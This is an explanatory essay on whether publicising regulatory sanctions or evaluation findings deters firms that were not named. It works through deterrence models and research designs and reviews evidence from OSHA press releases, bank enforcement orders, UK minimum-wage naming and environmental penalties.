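# Does publicising sanctions or evaluation findings deter an industry beyond the named firms?

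## What does it mean to deter firms that were not named?

Deterrence is the prevention of wrongdoing through fear of the consequences. Regulators depend on it because they can watch only a small part of what they regulate. In 2016 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections, which reached less than one per cent of the 8 million workplaces under their rules, according to *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017). A penalty that changed only the firm that paid it would do little about the rest, so some regulators publish their penalties and hope that other firms take notice. Outside bodies also publish test results and scores for named companies, including AI developers, which may or may not change how other companies in the industry behave.

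A published sanction is a regulator's public statement that a named firm broke a rule and received a stated penalty. An evaluation finding is a published result of testing, auditing or scoring a named developer or its product, with no penalty attached. The named firm is the one the publication identifies, and an unnamed firm is any other firm in the same industry. Some evaluators need the developer's agreement, and a consented publication is one that the developer could have refused, delayed or edited. Outsiders may still learn something from a developer's silence if the argument that economists call unravelling holds. In that argument, good firms disclose first, everyone reads silence as bad news, and nearly every firm ends up disclosing.

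Specific deterrence is the effect of a sanction on the later conduct of the firm that received it. General deterrence is the effect on firms that did not receive it but fear one. As criminologists use the terms, both effects depend on fear. Williams and Hawkins, in *Perceptual Research on General Deterrence*, say specific deterrence occurs when people who have been sanctioned hold back because they fear a second sanction.

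An unnamed firm can also change for reasons other than fear. The broader term, spillover, covers any change, good or bad, that a publication about a named firm causes in unnamed firms. Johnson points out that the US has hundreds of workplace safety standards, and even a well-meaning employer may fall short of some of them. A detailed account of a neighbour's violations can teach that employer what a rule requires. Staff who read the account may ask for safer conditions or higher pay, or leave. Customers may start asking questions. Managers may adopt a precaution because their rivals have, or copy a violation because they learned how long a rival got away with it.

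A penalty can change the behaviour of unnamed firms through the market. If it makes one producer less competitive, its rivals may produce more and so do more harm, an effect called enforcement leakage. In *Enforcement Spillovers*, Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack (2017) class enforcement spillovers as a form of general deterrence, although this market effect doesn't involve fear of a penalty.

The distinction matters if the regulator stops inspecting, because a firm that has learned how to guard a machine will probably go on guarding it, while one that guards it only because it expects a fine may stop.

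### The firm's calculation

Most economic work on deterrence starts from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. He meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery and murder. *The Role of Experience in Deterring Crime* (Miceli, Segerson and Earnhart, 2022) gives the usual short version, that a person offends when the gain exceeds the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the sanction.

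For a firm, the gain from breaking a rule is often just the money it saves by not complying. Call that saving C. Let p be the chance of getting caught, as the firm's managers see it, F the fine, and R the loss that follows from publicity, such as departing customers or staff who demand higher wages. The firm breaks the rule when

C > p × (F + R).

Suppose a firm caught breaking a rule would pay a $10 million fine and lose another $30 million from the publicity. Managers at an unnamed firm put their chance of getting caught at 2%, so the expected cost of a breach is 2% of $40 million, or $0.8 million. After reading about a penalty at another firm, they raise their estimate to 5%, which brings the expected cost to $2 million. If compliance costs this firm $1.5 million, obeying the rule has become cheaper than breaking it. A firm that would have to spend $3 million on compliance would still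 break the rule unless its managers put their chance of getting caught above 7.5%.

Only firms with compliance costs between $0.8 million and $2 million change their conduct. The same shift in belief can therefore produce a large spillover in one industry and none in another, depending on how many firms have costs in that range. Firms may have been paying attention even if a study finds no change in conduct.

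Publicity can also deter by raising managers' estimate of R. Suppose managers had never considered that a penalty might reach the newspapers. At 2%, they would have counted only the fine, for an expected cost of $0.2 million. Once they learn that the regulator publishes its penalties, their expected cost rises to $0.8 million, even if they still put the odds at 2%.

In the formula, firms are indifferent to risk, so doubling p has the same effect as doubling F + R. Becker's framework does not require this assumption. He noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of conviction deters more than the severity of punishment, and showed that, within his framework, this would mean offenders like taking risks. This does not establish whether likelihood also matters more than severity for companies, and the formula is best read as a guide to which quantities matter.

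An evaluation finding needs a slightly different sum. Let q be the chance that an evaluator tests the firm and publishes the result, and L the loss the firm would suffer from comparing badly. It pays the firm to improve beforehand when the improvement costs less than

q × L,

assuming the improvement is enough to avoid the bad comparison. No breach is needed anywhere in this calculation. A developer that obeys every law can still come last in a table. And because evaluators may test most of the well-known firms in a field, q can be far higher than p. With q at 50% and L at only $4 million, the expected loss is $2 million, the same as in the sanction example after the news. Where publication requires consent, though, the developer partly controls q.

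### How one firm's penalty changes another's beliefs

All of this depends on p rising from 2% to 5%, and in the standard models p would not change. Miceli and colleagues explain that these models assume potential offenders already know the true chance of punishment, so they learn nothing new from someone else's penalty. Offending then stays constant as long as enforcement does.

Sah (1991), in *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime*, dropped that assumption. In this model, people estimate their chance of punishment from the information that reaches them, which comes largely from their own experience and that of acquaintances (Sah 1990, an earlier version of the paper). Two groups in similar economic circumstances can have different crime rates because their members have seen different things happen around them. Later work applied the idea to companies. Evans and colleagues describe firms revising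 their expected penalties in light of what has recently happened to others under the same regulator. A regulator's reputation is what firms believe about how likely it is to detect and punish a breach. A penalty against one firm can strengthen that reputation with all the others, but it can also weaken it if they suspect that a big case has used up the staff who might have investigated them.

Miceli and colleagues assume that people update by Bayes' rule, the standard method for adjusting a probability to new evidence. When people see someone punished, their estimate rises by the variance of their initial belief divided by their old estimate. (Variance measures how unsure people are; its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the estimate.) If the managers in the example began at 2% with a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points, seeing one rival punished would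 raise their estimate to 5%. With half that standard deviation, it would rise only to 2.75%. So a penalty should have the most effect where firms know least about the regulator, and later penalties should have less effect than early ones. This pattern may not appear if news works mainly by bringing the danger to mind, which Miceli and colleagues treat as another possible reading of their model.

Seeing a rival break the rule and escape punishment, however, lowers a firm's estimate of the chance of getting caught. In the example, the estimate falls only slightly, from 2% to about 1.94%, but if 2% is the true chance, there are 49 escapes for every punishment. Miceli and colleagues work through a case in which initial beliefs are right on average, the gains from offending are spread evenly, and everyone can see who offended and who was punished. The upward and downward revisions then cancel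 exactly, and total offending does not change. Firms behave better after seeing a punishment than after seeing an escape, but that difference alone does not mean that punishment has lowered the overall rate of offending.

Firms seldom see their rivals' undetected breaches. When a firm hears nothing about a rival, the rival may have got away with a breach or may have done nothing wrong, so the firm lowers its estimate of the risk of detection less than it would if it saw the rival get away with one.

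It is less clear that people learn from what happens to others than that they learn from what happens to themselves. Miceli and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Lochner in which people who had been arrested raised their estimate of the risk of arrest and people who had offended without being arrested lowered it, while outside information had little influence on either group. Rincke and Traxler (2011), in *Enforcement Spillovers*, did find that enforcement against some Austrian households that owed television licence fees affected others. They used snowfall as a source of chance variation in the number of local inspections. For every three evaders that inspectors detected, one additional household began to comply, and compliance rose among households that no inspector had visited.

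Firms pass on news of enforcement, at least to the firms they trade with. Almunia, Henning and colleagues (2025), in *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance*, ran an experiment in Uganda with letters about mismatches between what sellers and buyers had reported for value-added tax. Pairs of firms selected for the letters corrected 23.8% of the mismatches, fourteen times the rate among other pairs. Sellers made most of the corrections even when only the buyer had received a letter. But a letter about a firm's own transactions is much more direct than a news story about a competitor, so we can't infer much from the size of this response about the effect of a press release.

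### Why the effect is hard to measure

An improvement in unnamed firms' behaviour after a publication does not establish deterrence, partly because regulators do not choose which firms to name at random. They publicise their worst cases, which may cluster in places and trades where standards were low, or already changing, before publication. Asking firms directly does not solve this problem. Johnson describes a 2005 survey of 233 manufacturers by Thornton and colleagues, in which firms that could recall more penalties at other companies were also more likely to have taken steps to improve their environmental performance. The penalties may have prompted those steps, but a firm that already cares about compliance is also more likely to remember who was fined.

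Unnamed firms may also be reacting to the event that led to the penalty. A fatal explosion, for example, frightens plant managers who hear of it and may bring new insurance terms and legislation in the same year. To isolate the effect of publicising the penalty, a researcher needs similar firms that experienced the same events but did not hear about the penalty. Such firms may not exist in a small industry where everyone reads the same news.

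Breaches are recorded only where someone inspects, and publicity can change where inspections happen. If a press release leads workers at the most dangerous sites to complain, and their complaints bring inspectors, recorded violations could rise even as conditions improve. Johnson therefore looked separately at inspections the regulator had planned in advance, because events at the workplace did not trigger them.

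### Two research designs

Studies of spillover rely heavily on two ways of finding a fair comparison. One is regression discontinuity, which uses a cutoff. Cattaneo, Titiunik and Vazquez-Bare (2020), in *The Regression Discontinuity Design*, illustrate it with a scholarship for students who score at least 7 out of 10 in an entrance exam. Students who score just above 7 are probably much like those who score just below it, apart from the scholarship, so a jump in later grades at the cutoff is good evidence of the scholarship's effect. Comparing all winners with all losers would mostly compare strong students with weak ones.

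If a regulator issues a press release only when a fine passes a set amount, as the US workplace-safety agency did, researchers can study spillover by comparing the conduct of two groups: neighbours of firms fined just above the cutoff and neighbours of firms fined just below it. The comparison is not valid if firms or inspectors can nudge a fine to one side of the cutoff. Even a valid comparison measures only the effect near the cutoff, as Cattaneo and colleagues stress. A press release about a fine that barely qualified may not have the same influence as one about a record penalty.

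The other design is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) calls it the most widely used approach to causal questions in economics when researchers cannot run an experiment. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) summarises a famous example, Card and Krueger's 1994 study of fast-food employment. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Krueger compared employment in both states in February and November, and used the change in Pennsylvania to estimate how employment in New Jersey would have changed without the increase.

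Suppose injuries fall from 20 to 14 per thousand workers among firms that heard about a published penalty, and from 18 to 16 among similar firms that did not. The first group improved by 6 and the second by 2, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 4 injuries per thousand workers. The groups can start at different levels, but the estimate depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) defines as the assumption that the two groups' averages would have followed parallel paths if the treatment had never happened.

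Researchers usually check whether the groups followed parallel trends before the event. According to *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, this check is not conclusive, because the trends can still diverge afterwards for an unrelated reason.

Spillover can also bias the estimated effect of publication, because it may reach firms in the comparison group. If some of those firms heard about the penalty and improved, the estimate will be too small. If they are rivals that took business from the punished firm and did more harm as a result, the estimate will be too large.

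## Does publishing a sanction add anything to the sanction itself?

When a firm pays a fine and then appears in the local newspaper, neighbouring firms may be reacting to the fine or to the coverage. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) unintentionally made it possible to distinguish the two effects.

Until May 2009, OSHA's ten regional offices decided for themselves when to issue a press release about a penalty. The offices for New England and the Southeast did so at $40,000, the Midwest office did so at $100,000, and some offices hardly ever did. That month, headquarters told them all to issue a release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the regions. The offices sent their releases to local newspapers and trade publications. Johnson gives the example of a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, which received $73,275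 in penalties that spring. The Gainesville Times ran the story on the day of the release. David Michaels, who headed the agency from 2009 to 2017, called the approach "regulation by shaming".

### Fines on either side of the cutoff

Johnson compared the neighbours of workplaces fined just above the cutoff with the neighbours of those fined just below it, and there is little sign that anyone deliberately moved fines to one side. OSHA told its own staff about the cutoff but not the public, so employers had no reason to negotiate for a fine just below it. Officials told Johnson that they calculated penalties mechanically, which would have left inspectors little room to raise a fine to embarrass an employer they disliked. Consistent with this, fines did not bunch on either side of the cutoff, and workplaces just above it resembled those just below in union presence, past inspections and past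 violations. An earlier draft, *Public Safety Announcements* (Johnson, 2014), did show slightly more fines just above the cutoff, but similar bumps appeared at $30,000 and $50,000, probably because fines tend to be round numbers.

A fine of $40,000 might also deter neighbouring workplaces for reasons other than the press release. Johnson tested this with older cases, from 2002 to 2008, when only the New England and Southeast offices used the $40,000 cutoff for press releases. Neighbours of workplaces fined just over $40,000 had fewer violations afterwards in those two regions but not in the others.

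Penalties below the cutoff were also public, because OSHA posts its inspection records online, where Johnson got the data. The study therefore measures the effect of a regulator publicising a penalty in the news, compared with leaving it in a database that few people open.

### The size of the effect

The regional offices followed the rule loosely. They publicised some smaller penalties because the hazard was unusual, and missed some larger ones because the paperwork arrived late. In the sample of neighbours within 5 km, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points.

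Johnson therefore scaled up the results. Later inspections of same-sector workplaces within 5 km found 0.40 fewer violations if the original fine had crossed the cutoff. If the extra releases caused the whole difference, each release reduced violations by about 0.40 ÷ 0.24, or roughly 1.7. That is a 73% reduction from the 2.3 violations these workplaces would otherwise have averaged. The numbers in the 2017 draft are almost the same.

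The calculation for penalties works the same way. Johnson measured penalties in natural logarithms, which turn percentage changes into differences. Crossing the cutoff lowered neighbours' later penalties by 0.14 log points. Dividing by 0.24 gives 0.58, and Johnson's own estimate is 0.60, presumably from unrounded figures. Since e^−0.60 is about 0.55, penalties were about 45% lower than they would otherwise have been.

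Dividing by 0.24 also multiplies the uncertainty by about four. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in penalties is 17% to 64%. For the fall in violations within 5 km, it is 0.4 to 2.9, and 2.9 is more violations than these workplaces had to begin with. There is good evidence that the releases worked, but the 73% is a rough estimate.

The estimates are smaller for wider areas. Each area in the table includes the ones listed above it, and the percentages and intervals are calculated from Johnson's estimates and standard errors.

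| Distance from the named workplace | Fewer violations per inspection | Share of the average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 1.68 | 73% | 0.4 to 2.9 |
| Within 10 km | 0.84 | 37% | 0.0 to 1.6 |
| Within 25 km | 0.81 | 37% | 0.3 to 1.4 |
| Within 50 km | 0.66 | 30% | 0.2 to 1.2 |

In the 2017 draft, Johnson also looked at nearby workplaces in other sectors and found no effect at any distance. That makes sense if news spreads through trade publications and people who know each other's business, or if a roofing contractor thinks there is little to learn from a poultry plant.

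The improvement included dangerous violations as well as paperwork. Crossing the cutoff reduced the violations that inspectors rated most hazardous by about a quarter, from an average of 0.70 per inspection, and reduced repeated or wilful ones by about 40%, from 0.12. (These figures are for crossing the cutoff, so the effect of an actual release would be larger.)

Serious accidents also fell. OSHA inspects after a worker dies or an accident puts three or more in hospital, and Johnson counted those inspections over the following three years. In the 2017 draft, groups of neighbours near a fine above the cutoff had 0.13 fewer of these inspections, a drop of 47%. That is a very large effect for a rule that only sometimes produced a press release, and scaling it up as before would imply an impossible drop of more than 100%. The estimate is therefore better evidence that accidents fell than of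 how much they fell.

### Is one press release worth 210 inspections?

The study is best known for the claim in the 2020 article's abstract that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the improvement from a single press release. In the 2017 draft, the figure was "at least 40". The figure changed because Johnson counted a different area, while the effect of a release stayed almost the same.

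The 2017 figure covers only the 5 km circle. OSHA later carried out an average of 20 inspections in each group of neighbours. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces violations at the same workplace by 28% to 48%, and Johnson took the 73% reduction from a release to be two to three times as large. Multiplying 20 inspections by the lower multiple, two, gives 40. Using the 48% figure gives about 30, because 73% is only about 1.5 times 48%.

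The 2020 figure covers the 50 km circle, where the effect is weaker but there are far more workplaces. Johnson explained the calculation to the magazine Safety+Health using rounded numbers. About 311 inspections of same-industry workplaces take place within 50 km over three years, a release reduces violations at each by 30%, and an inspection reduces them by 48%. That gives

311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 194.

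The figures in the online appendix give a closer result. The 50 km sample has 390,329 inspections across 1,147 groups of neighbours, or about 340 per group. Replacing 311 with 340 gives 213. Johnson's exact inputs may differ slightly from both sets of figures, but the method is clear enough.

The 50 km estimate has a wide confidence interval, and the same formula gives about 55 inspections at one end and about 370 at the other. The comparison also includes a press release's effect on neighbouring workplaces, but includes an inspection's effect only on the workplace inspected. If news of ordinary inspections spreads, the formula understates their effect.

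A regulator also cannot add together the effects of separate releases. OSHA opened only about 150,000 inspections in the period, so a sample of 390,329 must include many of them several times, once for each fined workplace nearby. Ten releases in one city would reach many of the same managers, so there is no reason to expect them to have the effect of 2,100 inspections.

The formula could also understate the effect, because it counts only neighbours that OSHA later inspected, a small minority. If the rest improved as well, a release prevented many more violations than the formula includes.

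### Why did the neighbours improve?

In the firm's calculation from the previous section, publicity could affect p, the chance of getting caught, and R, the damage from bad publicity. Johnson argues mainly for an effect on R, particularly through what workers might do after reading the news.

The first piece of evidence is that press releases reduced violations more where the main newspaper was small, and small papers are more likely than big ones to cover a fine at a local factory. Among neighbours between 5 and 50 km away, a release reduced violations by 1.29 where the main newspaper served few postal areas, and by 0.42 where it served many. Sorting newspapers by national circulation gives a similar pattern (1.19 for smaller papers against 0.52 for larger ones), although that difference could easily be due to chance. If the neighbours' reaction depends on local coverage, they are probably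 not reacting to the fine alone.

Johnson also split the sample by how common unions were in the county. Among neighbours within 10 km, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations where unions were common and had no measurable effect where they were rare. The pattern was similar for right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by letting employees covered by a union contract decline to pay dues. Violations fell by 1.69 in states without such a law and did not fall in states with one. Johnson's explanation is that workers with bargaining power can use a news story to demand safer conditions, so employers fix problems in advance to avoid those demands.

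The null result for right-to-work states is more convincing than the one for counties with few union workplaces. Its confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about 0.3 violations, while the interval for those counties allows a fall of about one. But right-to-work states differ from other states in many ways, including other policies that favour employers, so unions may not fully explain the result.

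Customers can also punish a firm. *One press release on OSHA violations yields compliance equal to 210 inspections*, from Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after a press release about its safety violations. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but other suppliers would have had good reason to notice.

Johnson also tried to rule out the possibility that managers used the releases as a guide to what OSHA was looking for. A release describes specific violations, so managers using it this way should have fixed those kinds and left others alone. Crossing the cutoff reduced publicised and other kinds of violations by 0.22 each per inspection, which Johnson takes as evidence against this explanation. However, neighbours had fewer violations of the publicised kind to begin with, so the same drop is a 25% reduction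 in those and 15% in the rest. Some managers may therefore have been using the release as a guide.

Another argument against p is that the named workplaces improved. They had already been inspected and fined, so they could hardly have learned from their own press release that OSHA fines people. Crossing the cutoff was followed by 1.40 fewer violations at their later inspections. But when Johnson leaves out inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident, the estimate falls to 0.64 with a standard error of 0.74, which is too imprecise to support much of an argument.

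More recent work suggests that p and R are hard to separate here. In *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) compared tips from workers in counties where an OSHA fine led to a press release with tips in counties in the same state where a fine in the same industry, at about the same time, fell below OSHA's cutoff for a release. Across 554 releases between 2003 and 2023, tips about workplaces in the same industry and county rose by about 15% in the six months after a release.

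That is less than one extra tip per release, or about 400 in all. Heese and Leonelli estimate that these tips led OSHA to carry out 172 more inspections, which found 845 violations and resulted in $1.89 million in fines. An employer who read about a neighbour's fine and concluded that an inspection was now more likely would have been right.

The increase in tips was concentrated in states with strong unions and followed releases that newspapers covered, much the same pattern that Johnson found for violations. Unions may matter because they help workers bargain with an employer, as Johnson argues, or because they make it safer for workers to phone the regulator. In the second case, p would explain part of the effect that Johnson attributes to R. The increase was also concentrated after releases that told workers how to report a hazard, and workers reported more problems of the kind described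 in the release but not significantly more of other kinds.

Johnson finds fewer violations per inspection, and in the 2017 draft this result holds when only pre-planned inspections are counted. Heese and Leonelli find a higher total of violations uncovered through tips. Both can be true if most employers fix their violations while workers report more of the employers who don't.

Heese and Leonelli also find 144 fewer injuries over the following two years across all the releases they study. They print the underlying reduction as 0.48%, but their arithmetic only produces 144 if the reduction is 48%. It is hard to believe that less than one additional tip per release had an effect that large, unless the releases also changed employers' behaviour directly.

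### How long does it last, and where else would it work?

Johnson followed neighbours for three years and found no clear sign that the effect faded. Crossing the cutoff reduced violations by 0.42 in the first six months, 0.70 in the next six, 0.37 in the second year and 0.50 in the third, but these estimates are too imprecise to tell the periods apart. The increase in tips did disappear after about six months, perhaps because workers are more likely to call OSHA when they have recently read about it.

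The theory of learning in the previous section predicts that the twentieth release should work less well than the first, because firms already know what the regulator does. In the 2014 draft, Johnson looked at the two regions that had been using the $40,000 rule for years and found no detectable effect of releases after 2009. The later draft reports an effect in the same two regions between 2002 and 2008. These results would fit an industry that learns about a policy once and then stops reacting to each new example. But the 2014 split is weak evidence, because it used a short sample and Johnson labelled it "very preliminary".

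Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety to credit a press release when injuries fall in an area. The cutoff comparison addresses much of that objection, because most other influences should affect workplaces on both sides of the cutoff equally. Foulke also said that OSHA would never issue a release about an employer with a hundred minor violations and a $5,000 fine. He is right that this limits the evidence, which comes from fines near $40,000, already in the top 1%.

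The evidence also comes from one agency, with low fines and rare inspections. The average inspection led to about $4,600 in penalties, so a bad news story could easily cost a firm more than the fine. Johnson leaves open whether publicity would matter as much at a regulator such as the Environmental Protection Agency, which inspects more often and fines more heavily. Most of the workplaces were building sites and factories whose workers and managers read local news. The 5 km estimate has no obvious equivalent in an industry with a handful of large firms in different countries.

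OSHA largely stopped issuing the releases after the change of administration in 2017, which could have provided a second test. Barab (2017), a former deputy head of the agency, looked for press stories about violations that May and found very few. Johnson, in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*, estimated that the number of releases fell from a few dozen a month to four or five. OSHA was still issuing some in spring 2026, when its *News Releases* included one about a contractor cited for 7 wilful and 33 repeat violations after a fatal cave-in.

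If the releases had as large an effect as Johnson estimates, violations should have risen gradually after 2017 where local papers and unions were strong. Nobody seems to have published a test of this or an independent replication of the original result, although Johnson has made the data and code public. Heese and Leonelli come closest to a replication, but they use the same agency and cutoff and look mainly at a different outcome.

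In the same interview, Johnson described research by Jonas Heese and co-authors which found that companies committed more violations, of many kinds of regulation, after their town lost its local newspaper. This supports the idea that press coverage restrains firms, though a newspaper does much more than reprint a regulator's releases.

### Publicity also changes the regulator

OSHA's cutoff lets researchers isolate the effect of publicity because the regulator's behaviour is roughly the same on either side. When a whole enforcement system becomes public, the regulator's behaviour may change too.

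After a wave of failures among American savings and loan institutions, Congress passed a law in 1989 that required bank regulators to publish their enforcement orders, which had generally been confidential. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compares a sample of orders from before and after the change. Once the orders were public, regulators issued more of them, intervened sooner, and relied more on warning signs that outsiders could see. The orders also became longer and more complex, with more boilerplate.

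Regulators may have expected criticism if a bank collapsed while they stood by, and wanted their decisions to look defensible. Consistent with this, Kleymenova and Tomy found that regulators intervened sooner and more often in counties where more people read newspapers. The comparison across counties is important because the 1989 law was a large reform passed during a crisis, so a before-and-after comparison would include the effects of everything else that changed.

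Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* reports that publicising orders changed outcomes for banks as well as the conduct of their supervisors. In a 2020 version of the research, banks that received an order after the disclosure law were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than those that had received one before it, and they failed nearly nine months earlier. Chicago Booth reports that depositors withdrew their money once the orders were public, even though the banks had slightly improved their capital ratios.

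R can therefore be fatal for a bank, which ought to frighten other banks. But these results cover only the banks that received orders, so they don't show whether it did. They also don't cleanly separate the effect of publicity from that of the sanction. Regulators chose different banks for public orders, and chose them earlier, so these banks may have differed from those under secret orders. Some of the earlier failures may also reflect regulators' greater willingness to act, since regulators close failing banks.

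Publication can therefore raise p for unnamed firms even if they never read the news. If a regulator knows that the public is watching and starts issuing more orders, every firm faces a higher chance of receiving one. A study that compared an industry before and after such a law would count that as an effect of publicity. This would be right in a sense, but a regulator that only published its old decisions shouldn't expect the same result.

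### Naming employers who underpay

Britain began naming employers who break minimum wage law in 2011, with the stated aim of deterring others, as HRreview's *Employers who exploit minimum wage workers now to be named* reported at the time. According to the British Retail Consortium's *Revised policy on naming employers who break NMW law*, ministers revised the scheme in 2013, paused it in July 2018 and restarted it in 2020, raising the threshold for naming from £100 to £500 of unpaid wages. The government also promised to name employers more often and to explain common mistakes. Those explanations could help well-meaning employers who had never feared getting caught.

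The scheme can only deter employers who know about it. Resolution Foundation's *No shame, no gain?* (2021) found that only one in five of the business representatives interviewed had heard of it, and one of those had worked for a firm on the list. A long national list of employers is easier to miss than the news OSHA sent to papers that a firm's neighbours were likely to read.

The think tank's researchers also tested directly for deterrence by matching the naming records to data on underpayment in different parts of the economy. Resolution Foundation's *Government names and shames 500 firms for illegally under paying staff* describes the result as "some quantitative evidence" that underpayment fell in industries where the government had named a business. This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect on unnamed employers. The industry totals include the named firms, which may have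 started paying properly. Naming also follows an investigation, so industries with a named employer have usually had enforcement officers in them, and other employers may have been reacting to the officers.

A study like Johnson's could compare the local competitors of employers just above and just below the £500 threshold. Another could use the pause of 2018 to 2020, when naming stopped but officials kept enforcing the minimum wage, though the pandemic would make anything measured after the restart hard to interpret. Until someone does such a study, the British scheme adds little to the evidence from OSHA's cutoff about firms that were not named.

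## Do environmental penalties clean up other firms or shift pollution to rivals?

Environmental penalties usually come with publicity. Evans and colleagues describe how American regulators publicise their fines, trade journals summarise them, and plant managers hear about them from each other. Studies of pollution have no cutoff like the one at OSHA to separate the effect of the fine from the effect of the news, so they measure the spillover of enforcement as a whole. But they have better data on conduct, because large American plants must report their discharges into rivers every month whether or not an inspector visits, so researchers can follow plants that the regulator left alone.

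A fine may make other plants cleaner by strengthening the regulator's reputation, or dirtier if they expand when the fined plant cuts back, an effect called enforcement leakage.

### One fine and a whole state of paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills between 1988 and 1996. State agencies or regional offices of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited each mill's discharge of two common pollutants, suspended solids and organic matter that uses up oxygen as it decays. Shimshack and Ward examined how violations of those limits changed after a regulator fined a mill in the same state.

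In the year after a fine, the likelihood of a violation at mills across the state fell by about 64% on average. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, and that difference could easily be due to chance. So the fine seems to have worked mainly by strengthening the regulator's reputation with every mill.

The fines were modest, averaging $48,000, and their size seems to have mattered less than their existence. A fine that was 1% larger reduced violations by only about 0.11%. Fines were also rare. Eight of the 23 regulators imposed all 24 in the sample, so the estimate depends on few events. If managers learn less from later penalties than from early ones, a regulator that already fines mills every month shouldn't expect a 64% improvement from the next fine. The violation rate was also low to begin with, at about 2% of mills in an average month.

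Regulators tend to impose fines after a run of violations, and violations might have fallen anyway. Shimshack and Ward controlled for each mill's usual record. The timing also supports their case, because runs of violations died out within about four months, while a fine took more than five months on average to follow a violation. Mills might also have responded to a fine by hiding their violations. If so, they should have reported more violations in months when an inspector was there to check, but they did not do so in the year after a fine.

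The 44 formal orders and notices that regulators issued without a fine had no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on other mills. An inspection reduced violations at the inspected mill, but by much less than a fine did, and the effect had mostly disappeared by the second year. Shimshack and Ward did not test whether news of an inspection changed conduct at other mills.

Environmental penalties may lead other firms to clean up. Oregon DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, reports a survey in which 38% of companies had made changes in the past three years after hearing about its inspections, and only 14% after hearing about penalties against other firms. This doesn't contradict the paper-mill results. Inspections are far more common than fines (the paper-mill data include 2,132 inspections), so many more managers will have heard about one, even if a single fine has more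 influence than a single inspection.

### What managers remember

A fine can only strengthen a regulator's reputation if managers hear about it. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, tested this with the 233-firm survey that Johnson cites. They picked eight serious cases that the EPA had announced in the second half of 2000. In one, a Denver electroplating executive received a 12-month sentence after ignoring 56 warnings in ten years. In another, a steel company agreed to pay a $9 million penalty and spend $85 million on pollution controls. Interviewers telephoned firms in the same industry and area as each case and asked for the person responsible for environmental compliance.

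Only 42% of respondents recognised the case when interviewers described the offence. But 89% could identify some enforcement action against another firm, and 63% said their firm had taken some step towards compliance after hearing such news. Most respondents therefore knew that regulators punish polluters, even though many had missed or forgotten this particular penalty.

Thornton and colleagues doubt that fear explains most of those steps. Most of the firms were already complying, because they worried about their reputation with neighbours and customers or because they thought they should. News of a penalty reminded these firms to check that their routines were still working, and reassured them that competitors who cut corners could get caught. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, similarly thought that 20% of the public would obey any regulation,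 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would go along as long as the 5% were caught and punished.

The evidence for this explanation comes from managers' own accounts. They may have exaggerated how much they did, and some may not have wanted to describe their firm as frightened. But reminders would help explain why modest fines had such a large effect on paper mills. Shimshack and Ward list maintenance and staff attentiveness among the factors that determine whether a mill exceeds its limits, and a manager can improve both within weeks of reading about a fine.

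If reassurance is important, however, the expected-cost formula is incomplete, because firms that need reassurance comply only while they believe their competitors have to comply too. A regulator that stopped punishing the worst offenders could lose the cooperation of firms that had never thought about their own chance of getting caught.

### Lawsuits against industry leaders

The paper mills and the surveyed firms were mostly reacting to events in their own state. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers*, found a response across whole industries. They collected 1,278 environmental lawsuits against public companies between 2002 and 2020 and kept 87 in which the defendant was one of the top five firms in its industry and its shares returned at least 5% less than expected around the lawsuit.

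Over the next three years, other firms in the same narrow industry reduced their releases of toxic chemicals by 16.9%, compared with firms in related industries. They also disclosed more about their pollution. The improvement was expensive, as these firms' return on assets (profit as a share of everything a firm owns) fell by 1.5 percentage points on average, and fell most at the firms that cut releases the most.

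The 87 cases are the most alarming 7% of the lawsuits, so the 16.9% is a poor guide to how firms respond to an ordinary one. The cases were also chosen by their effect on share prices, and a leading firm's shares may fall because of bad news for the whole industry, such as weak demand, which would also reduce its competitors' output, profits and pollution. This explanation is less likely because the competitors adopted new pollution-control technology, which firms don't usually do in response to poor sales, and because they responded most strongly to lawsuits alleging harm to human health.

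### Plants near an enforcement action

Dasgupta, Huynh and Xia (2021), in *Joining Forces*, studied plants within 100 miles of a plant that had faced EPA enforcement. Plants whose parent companies sold products similar to the punished firm's cut their toxic releases over the next three years, relative to plants of firms in a broader product group. The reduction was about equal to the difference between a plant at the 60th percentile and one at the median. Companies report their own toxic releases, so Dasgupta and colleagues also checked air-quality monitors within a mile of the plants and found similar results.

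Nearby plants responded more when the penalty was larger. They also responded more when the EPA had taken no action in the area for five years, as the theory of learning predicts.

The cuts were about twice as large at plants within 100 miles of a socially responsible mutual fund (one that considers environmental or social goals) that held shares in the parent company. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that a nearby penalty alerts the fund to a risk, and that a fund based near a plant can press its managers more easily. They couldn't observe what the funds did at each plant. Companies that attract such funds may already care more about pollution, but the result held among plants whose parent companies had similar environmental scores.

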